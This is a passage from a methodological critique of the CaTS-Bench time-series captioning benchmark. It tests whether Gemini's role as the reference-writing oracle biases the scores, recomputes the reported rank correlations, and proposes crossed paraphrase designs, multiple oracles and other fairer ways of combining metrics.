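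Some unfaithful paraphrases would not be surprising. In a test by Tang and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the rewordings made with their ten instructions kept the meaning. Those instructions include changing the tense, which the CaTS-Bench prompt doesn't request, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Comparing the numbers in each caption before and after rewording would identify the cause on CaTS-Bench, and a program could do it in seconds.

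The accuracy of the means stated in Gemini's captions changes with the references, even though this metric doesn't use them. It is 0.375 with the original references, 0.333 with GPT-4o's wording and 0.536 with Gemma's. A language model extracts the stated means, and it may have extracted different values from the same captions on each run. If few captions stated a mean, a handful of such differences would be enough to cause these changes. This noise can't explain the changes in numeric fidelity, which relies on a fixed matching rule.

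In the published version's main results, Gemini's accuracy on means is also 82% to 100% in each of these four domains, far above any figure in the paraphrase test. The test therefore probably used an older set of candidate captions, an older extraction method, or both.

Judging by the numeric check, the rewording seems to have changed more than style for QwenVL and Idefics 2, which affects how to read the BLEU scores. Without these two candidates, Gemini loses the largest share of its BLEU with all three rewordings. With them included, there appears to be little or no bias in proportional terms, since Gemini loses 46% on average and the other five lose 40%, with QwenVL losing 46% and Idefics 2 losing 49%.

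Claude 3 Haiku is the fairest comparison among the remaining three, since no paraphraser belongs to its family:

| Share of BLEU lost | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38% | 54% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 52% | 42% |

Gemini's losses are larger by two to four percentage points. This suggests a small advantage from wording even in proportional terms, but a comparison with one other model can't establish it.

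### What rewording leaves in place

Zhou and colleagues conclude, mainly because the rankings changed little, that their scoring captures the meaning and factual quality of captions and doesn't reward mimicry of Gemini's style. The test can't support the claim about quality, because the paraphrases keep Gemini's choice of content. For example, a candidate that leaves out the global average still loses points after the reference for Papua New Guinea's death rate is faithfully reworded. Tao and colleagues' classifier could usually identify the writer of an image caption from keywords alone, so the influence of an oracle's choice of content may be large.

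A paraphraser that follows the prompt also has to keep the references' errors, such as the wrong percentage in the caption about India's productivity index. It may keep the order of the facts too, because the prompt asks for new sentence structures but not for a new order. ROUGE-L depends on order, so a candidate that arranges its facts as Gemini does could keep some of its advantage.

Rewording also replaces one style with another. When GPT-4o rewords a reference, the facts are still Gemini's but the words are GPT-4o's, so Gemini may benefit from the facts and GPT-4o from the wording. Zhou and colleagues used three paraphrasers, so the overall result is less likely to depend on one model's habits. But two of the three belong to the same family as a candidate, so no average over them is neutral.

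The test also leaves out the candidates most likely to mimic Gemini. The finetuned Idefics 2 learned directly from Gemini's captions and gained more than twice as much BLEU from synthetic references as Gemini did. Rescoring its existing captions against the three reworded sets would help show whether it mostly learned stock phrases or which facts to mention, since its score should fall much further in the first case.

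### A crossed design

With only one oracle, nobody can tell whether Gemini does well on the reworded references because it describes the data well or because it chose the facts in them. The solution is to use several oracles and have several models each reword every oracle's captions.

Suppose Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama each caption the same 549 series as oracles, with the same prompt and the same precomputed statistics. Each model then rewords all four sets, including its own, which gives 16 reworded sets of references in addition to the four originals. All four models also serve as candidates, along with others that wrote none of the references.

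Write s(m, o, p) for candidate m's score against references that oracle o wrote and paraphraser p reworded. A simple model of the scores is

s(m, o, p) = a(m) + b(o, p) + α·[m = o] + β·[m = p] + error,

where a bracket equals 1 if the two models are the same and 0 otherwise. The term a(m) is the candidate's general level, and b(o, p) is how easy that set of references is to match. The advantage from having written the original caption is α, which is mostly content selection plus any wording that survived the paraphrase. The advantage from having supplied the final wording is β.

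In the existing test, the oracle o is always Gemini, so α can't be separated from a(Gemini). With four oracles, each model is sometimes the oracle and sometimes not, and the difference between the two cases gives α. If we treat the small Llama candidate and the large Llama paraphraser as the same model, half the swing between GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision, or about 0.006 BLEU, is already a crude estimate of β.

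The sets that an oracle rewords itself are a control, because they go through the same rewriting but keep the same writer. Suppose Gemini's extra loss is 0.027 when other models reword its captions. If the extra loss is just as large when Gemini rewords them, the cause is the rewriting itself, for instance the instruction to avoid the original phrasing, not the removal of Gemini's general style. If the extra loss nearly disappears, Gemini's general style gave it the advantage. An intermediate result would mean that both contribute.

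The design needs 2,196 original captions and 8,784 rewordings, each a few sentences long. This is modest next to the 20,000 captions that Zhou and colleagues generated for the benchmark. The candidates would write their captions only once. A program should compare the numbers in every rewording with those in the original and request a new version if any have changed. Bootstrapping could provide confidence intervals by drawing 549 series at random with replacement, recalculating α and β, and repeating this a few thousand times.

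Fitting the model separately to the scores and to their logarithms would also be useful. The first fit measures advantages in points and the second in proportions, and on CaTS-Bench these have given different impressions of how much Gemini benefits.

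## Whether model rankings stay the same

Rewording the references lowered every candidate's BLEU, but someone choosing a model mostly needs to know how the candidates rank. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the six candidates' rankings before and after the rewording. They reasoned that similar rankings would show that the metrics measure content and numeric accuracy, while different rankings would suggest that the scores depend on Gemini's language.

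Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For n candidates without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. With six candidates, the formula simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of candidates in the same or opposite order, is the usual alternative and tends to give a lower number for the same two rankings.

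### The reported and recalculated correlations

The reported figures are averages of the correlations for the three paraphrasers (GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama). The last column shows these figures recalculated from the scores Zhou and colleagues published.

| Metric | Reported ρ | Recalculated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeBERTa score | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| METEOR | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.905 | 0.848 |
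| BLEU | 0.814 | 0.867 |
| Average | 0.927 | 0.926 |

The reported values are the main basis for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark measures content and doesn't reward mimicry of Gemini's style.

The BLEU calculation is short enough to show in full. These are the candidates' places with each wording of the references:

| Candidate | Gemini's original wording | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
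|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| QwenVL | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Idefics 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Σd² | – | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| ρ | – | 0.829 | 0.943 | 0.829 |

The mean of the three BLEU correlations is 0.867, not the reported 0.814. The paper does not explain how it averaged, but for SimCSE, DeBERTa score and METEOR, both the correlation and the p-value match plain averages over the three paraphrasers. If the same holds for BLEU, the reported correlation of 0.814 and p-value of 0.0557 fit individual correlations of 0.829, 0.714 and 0.899. Six candidates can produce 0.899 only if at least two of them tie. The published BLEU scores contain no ties, so the team probably calculated the correlations from slightly different scores.

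ROUGE-L supports the same conclusion. Its reported values are consistent with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.771, while the published scores give 0.829, 0.943 and 0.771. The two sets differ only for GPT-4o's wording, where second and fourth place are just 0.0015 apart, so a tiny change in the scores could reorder them. The two errors nearly cancel in the overall average. BLEU and ROUGE-L have the lowest correlations in either calculation, and they are the only two text metrics missing from the paper's charts of the rankings.

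### Why six candidates make a weak test

QwenVL and Idefics 2 rank fifth and sixth on BLEU with every wording of the reference captions, well behind the other models. A paraphrase was unlikely to lift Idefics 2 past GPT-4o, for example. Because these two models stay at the bottom, the correlation remains high even if the models above them change order.

To see how high, suppose that rewording the references shuffled the top four completely at random. The candidate that started first would be equally likely to land in any of the four places, so its expected d² would be (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5. The same goes for the candidate that started fourth. For second and third place it would be (1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5 each. The expected total is 10, and

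ρ = 1 − 10/35 = 0.714.

If the order of a benchmark's top four models were pure chance, the rank correlation would still average 0.714. If the rewording reversed the top four, they would move by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, giving Σd² = 20 and ρ = 0.429, which is still positive.

Against that baseline, BLEU's mean correlation of 0.867 is less impressive than it looks. The correlations for the top four candidates alone are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, a mean of 0.53. With the bottom two fixed, nine of the 24 possible orders of the top four would give a correlation of at least 0.829 across all six. If each of the three paraphrasers had independently shuffled the top four at random, the mean correlation for all six candidates would reach 0.867 about 7% of the time. So the BLEU ranking probably keeps some of its order near the top, but this test can't establish that.

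On SimCSE, by contrast, all six candidates keep their places with all three paraphrasers, so the ranking is stable under rewording, at least for these candidates. If the top four were shuffled independently for each paraphraser, they would keep their order all three times only once in 13,824 tries. On METEOR, the bottom two swap places with Llama's wording, as QwenVL narrowly passes Gemini.

### What the p-values and repeated runs measure

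The p-value for BLEU is 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the other four are below it. This difference is not a good reason to treat BLEU differently from the others. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings had no association. They clearly have some, because the strong models beat Idefics 2 under any wording. Rejecting that hypothesis therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the oracle's style affects the order of the leading models.

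Adding candidates would make the p-value smaller without fixing this. With 20 candidates, reversing the order of the top four would still give a ρ of 0.985 and a very small p-value, even though anyone using the benchmark to pick the best model would pick a different one.

The p-values are also rough. Of the 720 possible orders of six candidates, 21 give a correlation of 0.829 or more, so the exact two-sided p-value for that correlation is 42/720, or 0.058. The reported figures are consistent with the standard approximation, which gives 0.042. Averaging three p-values also doesn't produce a p-value for the average correlation.

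Zhou and colleagues offer the small variance over their three repeated runs as further evidence of reliability. A few of the variances were not small. The largest on the chart is 0.2, which is a standard deviation of 0.45 for a score that normally lies between 0 and 1. The typical standard deviation is about 0.001, the same as the BLEU gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku with the original references, so even this little noise could swap those two models in the ranking.

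Repeating a run can't reveal a bias toward Gemini's style, because all three runs compare the candidates with references written by the same oracle. Any advantage for that style appears in every run, so low variance between runs doesn't rule it out.

### Better measures of stability

Looking at the close pairs separately improves the analysis. Six candidates form 15 pairs, so checking each pair's original order against the three paraphrasers gives 45 comparisons. On BLEU, five of the 45 (11%) are reversed. All five are among the nine comparisons that involve only the top three models, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision, so more than half of those nine are reversed. Only the rate among the top three is useful to someone choosing between them.

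Researchers on other captioning benchmarks already separate closely matched pairs of models from easy ones. Cheng and colleagues sort their comparisons of image captions into four levels by how far apart the two models rank, then report how well each metric agrees with people at each level. For StyleInstructCaps, the speaking-style benchmark, Chandra and colleagues test whether each pair of systems differs by more than noise. They pair the scores by recording, so a difficult recording counts against both systems. On agreement with the speaker records, 101 of 105 pairs differ at p < 0.05. On a second dataset, four variants of one model score between 6.25 and 6.30 out of 10, and the differences among them are not statistically significant, so a change in their order would be no cause for concern.

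Score margins show changes that rankings miss. With Gemma's wording, Gemini still ranks first on BLEU, but its lead over GPT-4o falls from 25% to 5%. In points, the lead shrinks by 0.029 with GPT-4o's wording, 0.024 with Gemma's and 0.028 with Llama's. A bias that only widens the leader's margin doesn't change the ranking, and that is the kind of bias to look for when the oracle also ranks first.

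Those changes need intervals, which the team could get by bootstrapping over the series, as in the crossed design. Each draw should keep the number of series from each domain fixed, and the same sampled series should be used for every candidate and wording. The middle 95% of the recalculated changes in Gemini's lead would form the interval, and the team could also use the draws to count how often each pair of candidates swaps places.

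The intervals would also allow a more sensible hypothesis test. The team would decide how large a change in the lead it could tolerate, say 0.005 BLEU, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. A small or noisy sample would make stability harder to establish, whereas in the published test a correlation of 0.8 from only six candidates counts as evidence of stability.

### A larger comparison with the human-rewritten references

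CaTS-Bench reports scores against both the synthetic and the human-rewritten references for the 14 systems that were not finetuned on Gemini's captions. The correlation between the systems' rankings on the two sets of references, calculated from the published averages, is 0.82 for BLEU and 0.99 for SimCSE.

Gemini ranks first on BLEU with both reference sets, but the order below it changes. Switching from the human-rewritten references to the synthetic ones moves Gemma 3 12B from second to eighth and InternVL 2.5 38B from sixth to second. A developer choosing an open model by BLEU would therefore pick a different one depending on which references they used. Only 0.008 separates second from sixth place on the human-rewritten set, so some of the movement may be noise.

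This comparison can't isolate the effect of style, because the references differ in content as well as wording. A larger Gemma model also wrote some of the drafts that people edited, which may have helped Gemma 3 12B. But the contrast between BLEU and SimCSE matches the paraphrase test, and with 14 candidates, two weak models at the bottom are less likely to explain it.

### Stability checks in other benchmarks

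Most published checks change something other than the references. *CapProbe* (2026), a benchmark for detailed image captions, changed the evaluator. Its judge reads only a caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. Three judges gave quite different scores to the top three captioning models but ranked them in the same order. The paper attributes the gap in scores mainly to how readily each judge chooses the option to decline, since a judge that guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Three models have only six possible orders, so three judges ranking them at random would all agree once in 36 tries on average. *AVSCap* (2026), a video captioning benchmark, also compared three judges on three models, but it chose the models for their close overall scores, which makes agreement more informative.

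Chandra and colleagues had three judges score 14 systems for StyleInstructCaps, and the correlations between the judges' rankings ranged from 0.864 to 0.978. They are more cautious when they compare two abilities across nine or twelve systems, reporting those correlations only as descriptive statistics because there are so few systems. CaTS-Bench's paraphrase test includes only six systems.

The closest parallel in method is a study of multiple-choice tests, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. They drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions to see the range of possible scores. Most models did worse on these mixtures than on the original questions, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, which covers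 57 subjects. Yet Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the ranking by median score was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

That is a much stronger result than the one for CaTS-Bench, partly because there are more models. But the models' average accuracy ranges from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing would give, and a high correlation is easier to get with such a wide range. Even with a τ of 0.9 over 34 models, about 28 of the 561 pairs can be in opposite order, and those are likely to be pairs of models with similar scores.

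Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions that the models read, so the models' answers could change, whereas CaTS-Bench keeps the models' captions fixed and rewords only the reference captions. The multiple-choice result suggests that models cope about equally well with unfamiliar phrasing, but it isn't evidence that a metric like BLEU scores them evenly when the reference resembles one model's writing.

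### A stable ranking can be wrong

A ranking can stay the same when the references are reworded and still be a poor guide to quality. For example, if a benchmark ranked models by the average length of their captions, rewording the references would give a correlation of 1 on every test. Stability shows only that one particular change didn't affect the order. Testing whether better models rank higher requires independent evidence of which models are better.

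When Freitag and colleagues replaced ordinary translation references with heavily reworded ones, the BLEU ranking changed and moved closer to the human ranking. By the standard that Zhou and colleagues set, that change would have counted against the benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between consistency and accuracy in the answers of individual models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that answered more consistently across paraphrases tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

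Chandra and colleagues checked both stability and correctness. The agreement between their three judges is evidence of stability. To test correctness, they played recordings to 13 listeners, who chose the better of two captions for each of 100 pairs. A ranking fitted to these votes alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.895 with the judges' combined ranking and a τ of 0.780, meaning that 10 of the 91 pairs of systems were in opposite order. The majority of listeners agreed with the judges on 14 of the 15 caption pairs with the largest score gaps, but on only 11 of the 15 with the smallest, which is too few to rule out guessing.

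## Whether the oracle's lead on many metrics shows quality

Zhou and colleagues also argue from which model comes out on top. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash keeps its superior rank on most metrics whatever the wording of the references, and they call this "consistent dominance". They conclude that Gemini was a good choice of oracle, and that its lead comes from ability and not from a bias in the benchmark. The argument has these steps:

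1. Gemini ranks first on most metrics with every wording of the references.
2. A model that does this writes the best captions.
3. So Gemini's lead reflects its ability and not a bias towards it.
4. A model with that ability is a sound choice of oracle.

### What dominance can mean

A model is strictly dominant if it ranks first on every metric, in which case nobody has to decide how much each metric should count. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models. It discusses a condition called weak Pareto, which requires the combined ranking to place model A above model B if every metric does. A strictly dominant model therefore wins under any method that meets this condition.

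The weaker forms are ranking first on most metrics, having more first places than any other model, and having the best average rank. Different models can satisfy them, and there may be no model that ranks first on most metrics.

### Counting the first places

The scores from the paraphrase test show who leads on each metric:

| Metric | Gemini's original wording | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
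|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa score | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| ROUGE-L | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Llama 3.2 Vision |
| BLEU | Gemini | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama 3.2 Vision |
| SimCSE | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| METEOR | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision |
| Numeric fidelity | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision |
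| Stated means | Idefics 2 | Idefics 2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Stated maxima | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Stated minima | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

Across the five text metrics and four wordings, Gemini has 9 of the 20 first places, Llama 3.2 Vision has 6 and GPT-4o has 5. Gemini leads on three of the five metrics with its own wording, three with Gemma's, two with GPT-4o's and one with Llama's. It never leads on numeric fidelity or any of the three statistics. It therefore leads on at most three of the nine metrics with any one wording, so the first premise is false if "superior rank" means first place.

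The paper's ranking charts make the claim look even weaker. They leave out BLEU and ROUGE-L, two of Gemini's best metrics, and show Gemini ranking first only on DeBERTa score.

"Superior rank" could also mean a place near the top. Gemini is first or second on seven of the nine metrics with its own wording, six with GPT-4o's or Gemma's, and five with Llama's, so the premise is true on this reading. But GPT-4o is also first or second on at least five metrics with every wording, so this looser standard doesn't distinguish Gemini from GPT-4o.

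Average rank is the most favourable measure for Gemini. On the five text metrics, the three leading models average as follows, with tied models sharing the places they occupy:

| Candidate | Gemini's original wording | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

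Each of these models has the best average when it, or a larger relative, supplied the wording. Gemini also has the best average with Gemma's wording, which is some evidence in its favour, since Gemma's wording didn't seem to help Gemini on BLEU. Across the three reworded sets, Gemini and GPT-4o both average 2.2.

### Several metrics but one reference

Even a lead on all five text metrics would be weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because all five compare a caption with the same reference. If the reference includes a comparison with the global average, a caption that also includes it tends to score higher on all five.

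Automatic metrics also tend to rank systems alike. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared metrics on nine datasets of translations, summaries, dialogue and image descriptions. On average, two automatic metrics ordered 20% of system pairs differently, while an automatic metric and a human rating ordered 35% differently. When they trained a program to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics, the correlation between its predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. They concluded that reporting several metrics with similar rankings adds little information.

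However, metrics can also agree because one model is better than the others. Human ratings of different qualities, such as readability and accuracy, disagreed on only 16% of pairs, and the paper suggests that good systems are good in several ways. A model that leads on five metrics might therefore be the best model, or it might resemble the reference that all five use.

A likelihood ratio shows how little the lead does to separate these explanations. Let Q be the hypothesis that Gemini writes the best captions, and B the hypothesis that another candidate does but the references favour Gemini. For evidence E,

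odds of Q against B after E = odds before E × P(E | Q) / P(E | B).

Suppose Q and B start out equally likely, and Gemini would lead with probability 0.9 under Q and 0.75 under B. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, so Gemini's lead raises the probability of Q from 50% to only about 55%. These numbers are invented, but a high value under B is plausible because in Xu and colleagues' translation study, each of three models ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the benchmark, and at most one could have been the best.

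Once the reference has favoured Gemini on one metric, leads on the others are likely under B too, so the five metrics are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent would give a ratio of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and raise the probability to 71%. If the metrics always agreed, the other four would add nothing and the probability would stay at 55%.

Suppose an unrelated model writes the references, and the probability that Gemini leads is 0.6 under Q and 0.15 under B. A lead would then be four times as likely under Q, and would raise the probability of Q from 50% to 80%. Losing the lead would lower it from 50% to 32%. This test is more informative because the two hypotheses predict different results.

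Rewording Gemini's captions falls somewhere in between, because it leaves Gemini's choice of facts in place.

### A model that dominates by imitation

The published results also contain a counterexample to the second premise. When scored against the synthetic references, the finetuned Idefics 2 ranks first among all 20 systems on all five text metrics. If the premise were true, this model would write the best captions in the benchmark.

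The checks against the data don't support the idea that the finetuned Idefics 2 describes time series better than Gemini, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. It ranks fifth on stated means and ninth on both maxima and minima, and Gemini is more accurate on all three. Accuracy on three statistics is only part of quality, but the simplest explanation for Idefics 2's clean sweep is that it learned from Gemini's captions.

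### Combining metrics into one ranking

When no model is best on every metric, the winner can depend on how the metrics are combined. The usual method is to average the scores. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) criticize this in *What are the best systems?* because a metric on a larger scale can decide the result by itself, and they recommend combining ranks instead.

Their ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking σ that minimizes

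Σ d(σₜ, σ),

where σₜ is the ranking by metric t and d counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in opposite order. If one model beats every other on a majority of metrics, the Kemeny consensus always places it first. Finding this ranking can take too long when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks and puts the lowest total first. They tried averaging and two versions of the Borda count on nine datasets of generated text, and on eight of them the three procedures chose three different winners.

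CaTS-Bench has the same problem. These are the places of Gemini and GPT-4o against the human-rewritten references, among the 14 systems that were not finetuned on Gemini's captions:

| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa score | 1 | 2 |
| SimCSE | 2 | 1 |
| BLEU | 1 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 4 |
| METEOR | 3 | 1 |
| Numeric fidelity | 1 | 4 |
| Stated means | 3 | 2 |
| Stated maxima | 3 | 1 |
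| Stated minima | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 19 |

Gemini wins the Borda count by one point, but GPT-4o ranks first in the Kemeny consensus because it beats Gemini on five of the nine metrics and each of the other 12 systems on a majority of them.

The Borda result also depends on including InternVL 2.5 38B, which is not close to winning. InternVL beats GPT-4o by 0.003 on ROUGE-L and by 0.001 on numeric fidelity, but does not beat Gemini on any metric. Without InternVL, GPT-4o's total falls to 17 while Gemini's stays at 18, so GPT-4o wins with the lower total.

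Gordienko and colleagues found that this kind of instability was common in published results for the MMLU test when they ranked models by accuracy, speed and length of output. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. Comparing models in pairs and preferring the one that wins on most metrics avoids this but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found cycles in 51 subjects. They also identified patterns in the metrics' rankings that rule cycles out, so benchmark builders can check for them before relying on majorities.

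Similar metrics can also count the same strength several times. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes that near-duplicate tasks in a benchmark should share their weight, so that adding another barely affects the rest. The same idea applies to metrics. If BLEU and ROUGE-L share one vote, because both count shared word sequences, and the three statistics share another, GPT-4o's five-to-four majority over Gemini becomes a three-to-three tie. Other groupings are just as defensible, and the method requires the benchmark's designer to decide what counts as similar.

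*BenchScope* (2026) shows how much such choices can affect the top of a large leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. Removing one benchmark that largely duplicated another barely changed the overall ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth. Drawing the six benchmarks' weights at random 10,000 times changed the leader in 38% of the draws.

These methods show that Gemini and GPT-4o are too close on CaTS-Bench to call either dominant. But the methods can't correct a bias that the metrics share. If the references favour Gemini on BLEU, ROUGE-L and DeBERTa score, combining the three metrics in a better way won't remove that advantage.

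### What evidence would support the argument

Gemini's lead would be good evidence of quality if it persisted with a different oracle, appeared on data-based metrics, and matched the preferences of readers who didn't know which model wrote each caption. Each condition removes one way that resemblance to the references could produce the lead. CaTS-Bench provides part of this evidence.

Scoring against the human-rewritten references comes closest to changing the oracle. Gemini leads the untuned systems in the main results on DeBERTa score, BLEU, ROUGE-L and numeric fidelity. This is good evidence of its ability, since people had substantially rewritten many of the drafts. But Gemini wrote some of those drafts, and the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both beat it on numeric fidelity. In the first version, Zhou and colleagues scored 16 untuned systems against the smaller human-edited set. Gemini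 led only on the same three text metrics, by just 0.0002 on DeBERTa score, and came eleventh on METEOR.

On the data-based metrics, Gemini ranks third among the untuned systems for means, maxima and minima, behind GPT-4o and QwenVL PAL. Its role in extracting the claims doesn't seem to explain its high rank, since the top five models on means, including Gemini, were the same with either of the other two extractors.

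Zhou and colleagues report no test of which captions readers prefer, only of whether readers could spot the ones that a model wrote.

The fourth step, from Gemini's ability as a candidate to its suitability as an oracle, also needs separate evidence. The two tasks differ, so Gemini's rank as a candidate is only a rough guide to how well it writes references. The manual check of its reference captions is much more direct evidence of their accuracy. But the captions could pass that check and still give Gemini an unfair advantage because it wrote them.

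## Human rewriting, several oracles and checks against the data

A remedy for an oracle's bias can stop the oracle's wording from affecting the scores without correcting for its choice of content or its errors. The main remedies should affect these three traits roughly as follows.

| Remedy | Oracle's wording | Oracle's content selection | Oracle's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rewrite model drafts | weaker, depending on how much they change | may largely survive | probably mostly gone |
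| Several oracles write references | weaker, except for shared habits | weaker, except for what their prompt asks for | weaker, except for shared errors |
| A program or judge checks claims against the data | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| A model answers questions from the caption | little effect | the question writer's choices take its place | errors in the answer key take their place |

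### How two authors edited the drafts

Zhou and colleagues list the rules that the two authors followed when they edited the four models' drafts for CaTS-Bench. The editors cut anything they couldn't verify from the series, the plot or the metadata, including guesses about causes. They varied sentence openings, phrasing and structure. They named clear shapes, such as a V, and included maxima, minima, averages and percentage changes where relevant.

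The ban on speculation deals with errors, and the rules on variety deal with wording. The other rules add the editors' own ideas about content, which are close to the instructions in the candidates' prompt.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the text changed between draft and final caption using the word error rate (word edits divided by length), ROUGE-L, and the Jaccard overlap of the numbers in the two texts. The Jaccard overlap is the count of numbers that appear in both texts divided by the count that appear in either.

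| Domain | Captions | Word error rate | ROUGE-L | Overlap of numbers | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border crossings | 323 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.51 | +28 |
| Walmart sales | 109 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.33 | +21 |
| Diet | 211 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.62 | +27 |
| Carbon dioxide | 100 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.67 | +19 |
| Agriculture | 167 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.89 | +8 |
| Crime | 153 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.85 | +1 |
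| Demography | 120 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.96 | +5 |
| Online retail | 111 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.82 | −11 |
| COVID-19 | 300 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −3 |
| Road injuries | 152 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.86 | +3 |
| Average over domains | – | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.74 | +10 |

The word error rate averages 0.60 but varies widely across domains. Gemini's candidate captions, which nobody edited into references, have an average ROUGE-L of 0.283 against the human-rewritten set. The final captions for border crossings and Walmart sales are about as different from their own drafts, so little of the drafts' phrasing can be left. By contrast, a typical road injury reference is a model's caption with a few words changed. Road injuries, COVID-19 and online retail have 563 captions, about a third of the set, and they count for three tenths of each final score because every domain has equal weight.

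The numbers in a caption are the best available sign of whether the editors kept the draft's choice of facts. An overlap of 0.74 means two captions with six numbers each share about five of them. In agriculture, the editors changed much of the wording but kept nearly all the numbers, so they probably removed much of the models' style and kept most of their choice of facts.

A low overlap is harder to interpret. If a draft has four numbers and the editor keeps all four and adds eight, the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. Walmart sales has the same overlap, and its captions grew by 21 tokens on average, so the editors may have kept everything the drafts mentioned and added to it. Measuring the share of each draft's numbers that remain in the final caption would settle this without new annotation.

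### Whether the editors followed the drafts

People who start from a draft may keep its facts and their order, even if they would have chosen others on a blank page. The corrected Hindi translations discussed earlier suggest that this anchoring happens, because they stayed close to the output of the system that drafted them. Zhou and colleagues describe the drafts as "structural scaffolds", so they presumably meant some of the structure to carry over.

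The editing statistics can't measure anchoring, because they show how far the editors moved from the drafts but not what they would have written without them. To measure it with a control group, the two editors could write captions from scratch for 100 series and edit drafts for another 100, with series assigned at random. If the models that wrote the drafts score relatively better against the edited captions than against those written from scratch, the drafts are still influencing the scores.

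Splitting the existing scores by domain would take less work. Anchoring should help the draft writers most in road injuries and least in border crossings. But the evidence would be weaker, because a model may simply be better at describing one kind of series than another.

The editing probably removed most factual errors, but the manual check of claims covered only the synthetic captions, and Zhou and colleagues give no matching figure for the rewritten ones. Editors can also make new mistakes when they add averages and percentage changes.

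### References from several oracles

Using several oracles dilutes each one's advantage. Suppose, as in one of the earlier estimates, that Gemini gains 0.026 BLEU from references it wrote. If Gemini and three unrelated models each caption every series, and a candidate's score is its average over the four sets, Gemini's advantage falls to 0.0065. If the other three oracles have equal advantages on their own references, the biases cancel in comparisons among the four. A fifth model that wrote no references still has a disadvantage of 0.0065 against each of them.

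Averaging doesn't remove habits that the oracles share. Write the bias of oracle o's references towards candidate m as

bias(m, o) = c(m) + e(m, o),

where c(m) is common to all the oracles and e(m, o) is particular to one. If the particular parts are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average over K oracles has a standard deviation of σ/√K. With σ = 0.02, going from one oracle to four halves this to 0.01. A common part of 0.01 stays at 0.01 however many oracles there are.

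Captions from different oracles may have features in common because the oracles share a prompt or training data. If the prompt tells every oracle to compare the series with global norms, captions that make that comparison will score higher against all the references. The evidence on style is mildly reassuring, at least for two models. In Zhou and colleagues' similarity comparisons, captions by GPT-4o and Gemini were less like each other than like human captions, both on CaTS-Bench and on stock prices. If the two models had a strong common style that people lack, their captions should have been most like each other, though average similarity is a crude measure of style.

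How the references are combined also matters. Standard BLEU gives credit for a match with any reference, so an oracle can keep most of its advantage, as with added paraphrases. Scoring against each set separately and averaging the results avoids this. A stricter rule is to score each candidate only against references from other model families. Candidates are then scored against different references, some easier to match than others, so the analysis has to estimate each set's difficulty, as in the crossed paraphrase design.

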